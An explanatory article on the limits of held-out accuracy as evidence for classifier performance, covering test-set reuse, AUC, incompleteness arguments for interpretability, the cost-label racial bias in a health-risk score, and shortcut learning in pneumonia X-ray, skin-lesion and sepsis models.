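# Why held-out accuracy does not describe a classifier's real-world performance, and what interpretability can add

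## What a test score measures and what it assumes

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam" or chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers rarely write the sorting rule by hand. They collect examples whose correct category, or label, they already know, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. People in the field call the finished program a model.

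Before anyone uses a classifier, its developers usually test it on labelled examples that they kept out of training. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy, or test accuracy. A hospital or bank may then deploy the model, which means using it on new cases where its outputs affect decisions. Held-out accuracy is often the main evidence in the model's favour at that point, and researchers have long disagreed about how strong that evidence is.

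Three papers by computer scientists are central to that disagreement. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) tried to clarify what researchers mean when they call a model "interpretable" and why they want such models, since many papers used the word without defining it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand, and sought a way to test claims against that definition. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand from the start.

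Rudin calls a model a "black box" if its computation is too complicated for any person to follow, or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of if-then rules, so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's predictions produced by a separate procedure after training. For images, it is often a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the output.

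### Training data and test data

Developers randomly set aside part of a single collection of labelled examples (a fifth, say) as the test set and train the classifier on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

The split is necessary because a model can do well on its training examples by memorizing them. A program that stored every training email with its label would score 100% on those emails but be useless on new ones. Testing it on emails outside the training set reveals this failure.

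A test set no longer gives a fair estimate of a model's error once it has been used to choose that model. If a team trains a hundred models, scores them all on the same test set and keeps the best, part of that model's lead is luck with those particular examples. Its test error will therefore underestimate its true error, "sometimes substantially" (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). To avoid this, careful teams choose between models on a third portion of the data, the validation set, and use the test set only once, at the end.

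Public benchmarks cannot follow that rule, because many teams compare models on the same test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how large the resulting error can be. If the choice of k models does not depend on the n test cases, all k scores are accurate to within roughly √(log k / n). If each new model may depend on earlier scores, the bias can grow to roughly √(k/n). For a hundred models and 10,000 test cases, these values are about 2 and 10 percentage points. The worst case seems to be uncommon. The paper cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks stayed useful after years of reuse, and partly explains this by how similar the competing models' predictions are.

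### Accuracy and AUC

Take the X-ray classifier and call "pneumonia" the positive category. Each test case is then a true positive (ill, and the model flags it), a true negative (healthy, no flag), a false positive (healthy, but the model flags it) or a false negative (ill, but the model misses it). The textbook formula for accuracy, here from Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, uses the four counts:

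$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}$$

Accuracy is misleading when one category is rare. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a classifier that labels everyone "no pneumonia" is 95% accurate but detects none of the cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calls accuracy inappropriate for such data.

Most classifiers produce a score, such as a risk between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that score into a category. A lower threshold catches more positive cases, such as ill patients, but raises more false alarms. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate positive from negative cases without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of positives that the model catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it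 equals the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) computes this area by adding up thin strips under the curve and also by counting the positive-negative pairs that the model ranks correctly.

If three ill patients have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy patients have 0.5 and 0.2, there are six ill–healthy pairs. The ill patient has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The program that outputs "no pneumonia" for everybody gives all patients the same score, so every pair is a tie. A tie counts as half, so the program's AUC is 0.5 despite its 95% accuracy.

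AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine where to set the threshold. Bandeira and colleagues also warn that the curve can be misleading when one category is much rarer than the other.

### What the score guarantees

Statisticians write P for the probability distribution that cases come from. For the X-ray classifier, P could describe the patients who arrive at one hospital's emergency department, each with an X-ray and a true diagnosis, and how common each kind of patient is. The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is that training, test and future cases are all independent draws from P. If it holds, accuracy on a random held-out sample estimates the model's average accuracy on future cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract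 about "aggregate performance on future data" from the training distribution.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list three conditions for inference from a test score: the test data must be independent of the model, drawn i.i.d., and sufficiently numerous.

The reasoning is short. Fix the trained model, and let *a* be the probability that it is right on a random case from P. Each test case is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands "correct" with probability *a*, and the measured accuracy *â* is the share of *n* tosses that landed that way. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

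$$\Pr\left(|\hat a - a| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, uses the inequality in this form, with error rates in place of accuracies. Fixing the trained model matters because the coin-toss comparison would fail if the choice of model depended on the test cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves the held-out bound by fixing the classifier first and then averaging over test cases.

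The argument does not depend on what happens inside the model, so the bound is the same for a three-line rule and a neural network with a billion parameters. This makes the bound general, but it gives no assurance about how the model reaches its answers.

Now some numbers. A model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

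$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or about 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 94.6% to 95.4%. If the developers drew fresh test sets again and again and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain *a*. (Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin, about 1.4 points either side, because it relies on no approximation and holds for any value of *a*.)

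Many test sets are far smaller. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect autism from brain scans, calculates the uncertainty in an accuracy of 95% on 60 people, which corresponds to 57 correct answers. The formula above would give an upper limit above 100%. The study uses a corrected version, the Wilson interval, which runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. One more mistake would have lowered the accuracy to 93.3%.

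Readers often have to calculate a score's uncertainty themselves. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, complains that accuracy "conflates an observed value with the uncertainty surrounding it". Anglin informally searched a psychology database for articles that report such scores for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

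Even a well-computed interval covers only sampling noise, which is the chance variation in which cases landed in the test set. It treats the model as fixed, so it does not show how much the accuracy would change if the developers trained the model again. It also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 10,000 X-rays came from 1,000 patients with ten images each, and the model always got a patient's images all right or all wrong. The test would then be worth 1,000 independent cases, and the standard error would be 0.69 points, about three times the figure above. A million independent cases from one hospital would shrink the margin to 0.04 points, but would not guarantee the same accuracy at another hospital.

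### Assumptions behind the score

Most people want to know a model's average accuracy on P only to decide whether to use the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as a matter of logic, in which a measurement supports a larger conclusion only when combined with assumptions that make the step valid. Getting from "it scored 95%" to "it will work well here" requires at least five such assumptions.

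Using a test score to estimate future accuracy assumes that future cases come from P, the same distribution as the test data. Cho's notes make this assumption, but a footnote describes it as "certainly not true in reality", though a reasonable starting point. In one of Lipton's examples, online shops add new products and their customers' preferences shift daily, so last year's test data no longer match the current market. Such a difference between the test data and the cases in deployment is called distribution shift.

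The label has to be the thing people care about. Rudin describes models of reoffending, used in American bail and parole decisions, that predict whether a person will be arrested within a certain time after release. Arrests are easy to find in records, but police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people, so a model could be very accurate about arrests and much less accurate about crimes. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of gap between the formal problem and what people want "incompleteness". Anglin points out that when labels come from human judgement, experts can reasonably disagree. Accuracy then measures agreement with whoever did the labelling.

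Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Say 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have pneumonia. One model misses 450 of them and raises 50 false alarms, while another misses 50 and raises 450. Both make 500 errors and score 95%, but most doctors would surely prefer the second. Bandeira and colleagues call the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter", because the right setting depends on how bad a miss and a false alarm are in the application, and the test data doesn't include that information.

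Overall accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor performance on some groups of patients. A model that is right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of patients and 77% of the time for the remaining tenth scores 95% overall. If that tenth were the patients over eighty, the hospital would want to know. Lipton adds that people deciding whether to give a model control may care "for which examples it is right" as well as how often. If it fails on cases that a person would have got right, there may always be some advantage in keeping a person in charge.

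A test score also assumes that using the model will not change the data, because a test set collected before deployment cannot reflect such changes. For example, lenders score applicants with models that use debt ratio as an input. Applicants can improve that ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending, but Lipton notes that this does not make them more able to repay. Lipton also considers models that forecast crime to help police decide where to send officers. Sending extra officers to a neighbourhood can lead to more arrests there. If those arrests are added to the training data, the model's forecasts help create the pattern that later seems to confirm them.

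## Incompleteness: what the score leaves out

Better data can address some of these assumptions. A hospital can test a classifier on its own patients, or calculate accuracy separately for patients over eighty. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, the first version of the paper introduced above, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) were more concerned with aims that nobody knows how to capture fully in a test.

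### The argument

People want more from a system than correct predictions. They may also want it to be safe, or not to discriminate. Developers can calculate accuracy on a test set, but they often cannot fully quantify these other criteria. For example, engineers cannot list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass to count as safe, and a bank cannot list every hidden factor that might make its credit scores discriminatory.

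A score covers only what someone has quantified, a point Doshi-Velez and Kim leave mostly implicit. Held-out accuracy depends only on the model's outputs and the labels, so a model can violate a requirement that the labels do not reflect and still score 100%.

If the system can explain its reasoning, people can check that reasoning against the criteria the score leaves out. Suppose a loan officer sees that a model marks applicants down for living in certain postcodes. The officer can object that this penalizes an ethnic minority, even if nobody thought about postcodes when designing the test.

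Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude that people need interpretability when the formal problem is incomplete. They call it a "popular fallback" and treat explanations as one of several ways to make the gaps visible. The weakest step in their argument is the assumption that people who see a model's reasoning can catch its faults. This requires an explanation that matches what the model computes and a reader who recognizes the fault. They wanted experiments to settle such questions and proposed three levels of evaluation, from tests with experts doing their real work to formal measures that involve no people.

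Writers often quote the claim that a single metric, such as accuracy, is "an incomplete description of most real-world tasks". *Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, credits the sentence to Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper, *A Roadmap*, and many writers have repeated that attribution. The sentence does not appear in the paper, and a newer chapter of Molnar's, *Goals of Interpretability*, does not repeat it. It is also a stronger claim than the paper makes, since Doshi-Velez and Kim do not estimate how many tasks are incomplete. Unless the sentence appears in another of their texts, the textbook is the safer source to cite.

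### Uncertainty and incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location that combines several sources of data. The estimate may be wrong, but engineers can calculate how wrong it is likely to be and plan for that. In machine learning, a small dataset or a limited sensor causes the same kind of uncertainty, which statisticians can express as a variance, a measure of how widely estimates scatter.

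Incompleteness produces "some kind of unquantified bias", an error whose size nobody has measured. Using expert knowledge to choose between models can introduce such a bias. For example, a team of doctors may prefer the model that fits their beliefs about a disease, and nobody can say how much this shifts the results.

Rudin's example of predicting arrests shows how the two can occur together. Let *â* be a model's measured accuracy about arrests, *a* its true accuracy about arrests, and *v* its accuracy about whether people commit new crimes, which is what a judge wants to know. Then

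$$\hat a - v = (\hat a - a) + (a - v)$$

If a model correctly predicts whether someone will be arrested for 80% of 10,000 people, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points. This margin reflects uncertainty, and more cases would shrink it. More arrest records would not shrink the error that comes from incompleteness. Suppose the records disagree with what people did in 10% of cases. In those cases, a correct prediction about arrest is a wrong prediction about crime, and vice versa. The model's accuracy about crime could then be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how many of the disagreements fall on its correct arrest predictions.

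In practice nobody knows the 10% figure either. If researchers could estimate it, perhaps with a confidential survey, they could bound the second bracket. A new measurement can therefore turn some incompleteness into uncertainty, by turning part of an unknown bias into an error of known size.

### Five scenarios

Doshi-Velez and Kim give five scenarios in which a problem is incomplete: scientific understanding, safety, ethics, mismatched objectives and trade-offs between several objectives.

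Scientists want knowledge, but nobody can fully define it, so developers cannot train a model to produce it directly. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, the best scientists can do is ask for explanations and convert those into knowledge. *Goals of Interpretability* describes researchers who trained a model to predict almond yields in orchards, then used interpretability methods to find how fertilizer and other features affected its predictions. Lipton warns that training only minimizes error, which a model can do by using correlations that are not causal. The researchers learned how fertilizer affected the model's predictions, and they would need an experiment to confirm that it affects the trees in the same way.

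Safety is hard to test because there are too many possible situations. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, have more than a billion combinations. Engineers can't try them all, and may not foresee every harmful output. An explanation of how the model works can suggest which cases to test. *Importance of Interpretability* describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose cyclist detector relies mainly on the two wheels of a bicycle. An engineer who learned this might think to test the detector on bicycles with side bags that partly cover the wheels.

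In the ethical scenario, people want a fair system, but their idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode completely. A lender can build in protections for particular groups and still miss a bias it did not anticipate. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text. Nobody set out to make these embeddings gender-biased, and researchers noticed the bias only afterwards.

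Objectives are mismatched when the system optimizes a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might recommend the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will follow it. An engineer might train a model to predict engine failures when the real goal is to build a better car.

Multi-objective trade-offs differ from the other scenarios because each aim may be well defined. Privacy, for example, can conflict with prediction quality or with non-discrimination. A lender that does not record applicants' race protects their privacy but finds it harder to check whether its decisions discriminate. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that people may not fully know the trade-off between such aims and may have to decide case by case. Interpretability seems to help least here. It might show what a model does with the applicants' data, but the lender would still have to decide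 how much privacy to give up.

### Lipton's version

Lipton reached a similar conclusion from the demand for interpretability. Common metrics such as accuracy and AUC require only predictions and labels. Lipton infers that a hospital or court that has these scores and still wants an interpretation probably has aims that the scores do not measure. On this view, people want interpretability when test-set performance, the formal objective, does not match the real consequences of using the model.

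One of Lipton's examples is a hiring algorithm, which should account for productivity, ethics and legality together. Nobody knows how to write ethics as a mathematical function. Lipton points out that if they did, they could solve the problem by adding it to the training objective. He also says that accuracy and AUC give little assurance that a model that predicts reoffending does not discriminate by race.

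Demand for interpretability suggests that people have aims the score leaves out, but this inference can fail. Lipton notes that some people may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if understanding it serves no obvious purpose. And if "trust" only means confidence that a model will perform well, people should be able to trust a sufficiently accurate model without interpreting it.

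An aim that predictions and labels cannot capture may still be measurable with additional information. Testers can add each patient's race or later health, for example, and calculate a new score. Researchers did this for a system that American hospitals were using on a very large scale.

### A health-risk score that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to select patients. The industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, with data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539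 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to calculate a risk score for each patient. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The hospital wanted to know who needed care, but the developers had trained the model to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. The choice was defensible because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record costs carefully, and one purpose of the programme was to save money. It was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged them by how accurately they predicted costs.

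By that standard, the scores treated Black and White patients nearly alike, so a test against the labels would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure. The reason was that the health system spent less on Black patients, by an average of $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The study relates this gap to barriers such as transport and work, to distrust, and to how doctors treat Black patients. A model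 that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models, each with a different label, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

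| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and none did badly on the others. The share of Black patients among the patients selected varied much more than predictive performance did, almost doubling from the first model to the last. A buyer who compared the three models only on how well they predicted total costs would have chosen the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

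Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

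The study by Obermeyer and colleagues is strong evidence that a model can predict its labels well and still fail at its purpose. It is weaker evidence that interpretability is the remedy, because the researchers found the fault by linking the model's inputs, scores and training objective to patients' health records, not by tracing its computation. Outsiders rarely have that much information about a commercial product. An explanation of individual scores would probably have shown that the model used earlier spending and diagnoses, which are sensible inputs for predicting cost. That might have prompted someone to ask whether cost was the right target, but the researchers needed health data to find out how much the choice mattered.

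### When a better measurement is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that people can formalize some criteria and then study them without interpretability. They cite fairness and privacy, where they say formal definitions led to a great deal of rigorous research.

In a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe four popular definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a system to give favourable decisions to different groups at the same rate. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a looser version for hiring, in which no group's rate should be below 80% of the highest group's. Equality of opportunity requires that people who merit a favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay, have the same chance of getting one whatever their group.

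Equality of opportunity and the 80% rule are both easy to calculate, but they can conflict. Imagine 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, of whom 60 in the first and 40 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves only the applicants who would repay. It satisfies equality of opportunity, since everyone who would repay gets a loan. But the second group's approval rate is only 67% of the first's, so the model fails the 80% rule. To pass without changing the first group's loans, the lender would have to make eight more loans in the second group, all to people who would not repay.

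Each definition also leaves something out. Kusner and Loftus point out that discrimination by employers can make it harder for some people to repay a loan, and equality of opportunity does not capture this. "Individual fairness" requires similar predictions for similar people, but someone has to decide who counts as similar. "Fairness through unawareness" removes sensitive data such as race from the inputs, but the health-risk software already did this and was still biased.

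Doshi-Velez and Kim's claim that such criteria are often hard to quantify completely is fairly well supported. Partial measurements can still be very useful, as the repair of the health-risk score shows. A lender could not learn which definition of fairness to adopt by reading a model's reasoning, so interpretability has no obvious advantage over a formal measure on that question.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that some systems do not need explanations, either because errors have no significant consequences or because people have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the system in real use. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Ad servers, presumably included because the stakes are low, are a doubtful example. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research which found that online ads for highly paid jobs were less likely to appear for women. One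 badly chosen ad does little harm, but a pattern across millions of people could affect who applies for those jobs.

A collision avoidance failure could kill hundreds of people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim still exempt these systems from the need for explanation because experience has given people good reason to trust them, despite their imperfections. On their account, high stakes alone do not make explanation necessary, and validation in the field can sometimes replace it. A newly trained classifier has not been validated this way when a hospital first deploys it.

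## Distribution shift and shortcuts: when new data differ from test data

A hospital that buys a classifier usually gets a test score measured on data from elsewhere. Its patients may be older than those in the test data, its scanners may come from another manufacturer, and its doctors may order X-rays for different reasons. The score's margin of error does not account for these differences.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

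Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Its accuracy is 90% however common pneumonia is, but 82% of the patients it flags have pneumonia at a hospital where 34% of patients do, compared with 8% at a hospital where 1% do. A change in the mix can also change accuracy. In the earlier example of a model that does worse on patients over eighty, overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 87% if they made up half of the patients instead of a tenth.

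In other cases the relation between a feature and the label changes. Let Q be the distribution in deployment, as opposed to P, with x for the input and y for the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes a "subpopulation shift", in which some labels become more or less common, from a "mechanism shift", in which cases with the same label look different:

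$$P(y) \neq Q(y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(x \mid y) \neq Q(x \mid y)$$

If only the label frequencies have changed, and the hospital knows the new ones, it can often adjust the predicted risks or move the threshold. A mechanism shift is harder to correct because someone has to find out which features no longer predict the label.

Using a model can also change the data, as in Lipton's examples of loan applicants who adjust their debt ratios and police forecasts that lead to more arrests. Similarly, if a medical alarm prompts doctors to treat a patient early and the illness never develops, the hospital's records show an alarm and no illness, which looks like a false positive. Retraining the model on those records would teach it to give lower scores to the patients it had helped.

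### How a shortcut wins a test

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but not in some settings where people will use the model. Many researchers prefer the term "spurious correlation". According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), they typically apply it to correlations that fail at test time or under a distribution shift.

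Imagine two features in an X-ray. One is a true sign of disease, which matches the diagnosis in 85% of patients at every hospital. The other is a marker printed by a particular scanner. The training hospital uses that scanner mostly for very sick patients, so the marker matches the diagnosis in 95% of patients. A new hospital uses the scanner for everyone, and the marker matches in 50%, no better than a coin toss.

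| Rule | Held-out accuracy at the training hospital | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the true sign | 85% | 85% |
| Follow the marker | 95% | 50% |

The held-out images come from the training hospital, so they contain the marker too. A team that goes by test score will therefore choose the marker rule, which is the wrong one, and a larger test set would only make the team more confident in that choice. If the developers later served both hospitals, the marker rule would be less accurate overall when more than about 22% of the patients came from the new hospital.

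A better training algorithm would not help. Suppose half the patients are ill and the two features make their mistakes independently. At the training hospital, the marker is right and the sign wrong for 14.25% of patients, and the reverse is true for 4.25%. So when the two disagree, the marker is right about three times out of four. The most accurate rule for that hospital always follows the marker and ignores the sign.

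Training can produce a classifier that relies on a shortcut even when it could easily learn the task without one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed this in linear classifiers and traced it to geometric and statistical imbalances that the shortcut creates in the training data.

Shortcuts are common in text as well. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small language model reached 89.4% accuracy on a popular dataset. The same kind of model, trained on the second sentence alone, reached 61.6%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the task requires both sentences, so the wording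 of the second must contain clues to many of the answers. The model trained on both sentences may also rely on these clues, and its 89.4% accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

Some shortcuts are easy to notice because the model's predictions are implausible. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models appeared to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. The same flaw would be harder to notice in a pneumonia detector, because its predictions would seem plausible.

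### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem using 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data, and they used the Indiana images only as an external test. The table gives the AUCs.

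| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a real drop could have gone undetected.

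The network trained on both sets had by far the best held-out score, 0.931, but it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when the researchers tested them separately. This happened because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. In the pooled data, most of the positive-negative pairs used to compute the AUC therefore contained one image from Mount Sinai and one from NIH. A network that recognizes the hospital can rank such pairs correctly without using the lungs. To measure the effect of hospital alone, Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and gave every patient the average pneumonia rate at their hospital. It had an AUC of 0.861.

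A separate network, trained only to recognize which hospital an image came from, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai.

At Indiana the jointly trained network's AUC fell to 0.815. That was still the highest of the three, so pooling the data did not obviously make the network worse, but the pooled test score greatly overstated how well it would perform at Indiana. The researchers set the threshold on each test set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. With these thresholds, 28% of the network's alarms were correct on the pooled data, compared with 1.3% at Indiana. Part of the fall occurred because pneumonia was much rarer at Indiana, but the share of negative cases that the network correctly cleared also dropped, from 71% to 23%.

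The hospitals differed in many ways, so the team also ran a more controlled experiment. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 at Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave AUCs of 0.849 on held-out data and 0.683 at Indiana.

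This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital an X-ray came from whenever that was informative. The evidence that they also got worse at Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap. Different labelling rules may also explain part of the difference between the hospitals. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the other two hospitals used.

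Developers can sometimes block a shortcut once they know about it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained so that its predictions did not depend on the direction from which the X-ray was taken. This network did better than a standard one at outside hospitals.

### How the researchers found the scanner marker

Rudin cites this study to argue for interpretability. Zech's team noticed that their network was picking up on the word "portable", which some scanners print on the image. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, the issue "would never have gone unnoticed".

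In a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech used heat maps, an explanation method, to examine a network trained on NIH images. On several X-rays, the heat map showed positive weight on the PORTABLE label and on the metal letters that technicians place beside patients to mark left or right. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the label carries information about disease.

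One of these maps is for an X-ray that the network gave a 5% risk of pneumonia, higher than its estimate for 97% of the images in the dataset. The visible signs of pneumonia were mostly in the lower right lung. Two of the most suspicious areas there lowered the network's estimate, and the bottom edge of the image raised it most. The network ranked the patient correctly for the wrong reason, and this kind of error can't be detected from accuracy alone.

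The published paper also reports that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy. Among portable scans, the pneumonia rate was 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours and distinctive text that indicated a portable scanner. Zech and colleagues write that these features "only became apparent to us after manual image review".

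So Rudin is wrong to imply that the team had no explanation of the model, but the heat maps support the broader claim that an explanation can expose a shortcut. They also leave much of the interpretation to the reader. A bright patch on a printed word is easy to interpret, but Zech could only guess what a bright lower edge meant, perhaps the way a particular scanner framed its images. Most single regions of an NIH image were enough for the hospital-recognition network to identify its origin, so there was often no single mark to find.

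Testing at other hospitals would not necessarily have exposed the network's reliance on the portable label either. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very sick patients, so the shortcut may well work there too. The shortcut is still of little use to a doctor, who already knows the patient is very sick and wants to know what is in the lungs. Zech and colleagues mention a more dangerous example. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat the collapse. A network that detects the tube could score well at many hospitals and then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department.

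### Ink on skin and alarms for sepsis

Skin cancer images also contain shortcuts. *Physics World* mentions a network for diagnosing malignant lesions that turned out to rely on rulers in the pictures. Winkler and colleagues (2019, *JAMA Dermatology*) examined how the violet ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots affected a network already on the market in Europe. They compared images of the same 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) with and without ink.

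The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. It caught 22 of the 23 melanomas in the unmarked images and all 23 in the marked ones. Since the lesions were the same, the ink is the obvious explanation for the extra false alarms. The network probably learned to associate ink with melanoma because doctors had marked many of the melanomas in the training images. AUC barely reflected this change, falling only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas and left their order mostly intact. When the researchers cropped the images to remove the ink, false alarms dropped to three.

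Hospitals also widely adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. Epic, the large American supplier of electronic health records that sold the model, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised alarms for 18% of all patients, and about one alarm in eight was correct, but it missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

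Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently, so the gap between those AUCs does not measure distribution shift alone. In October 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

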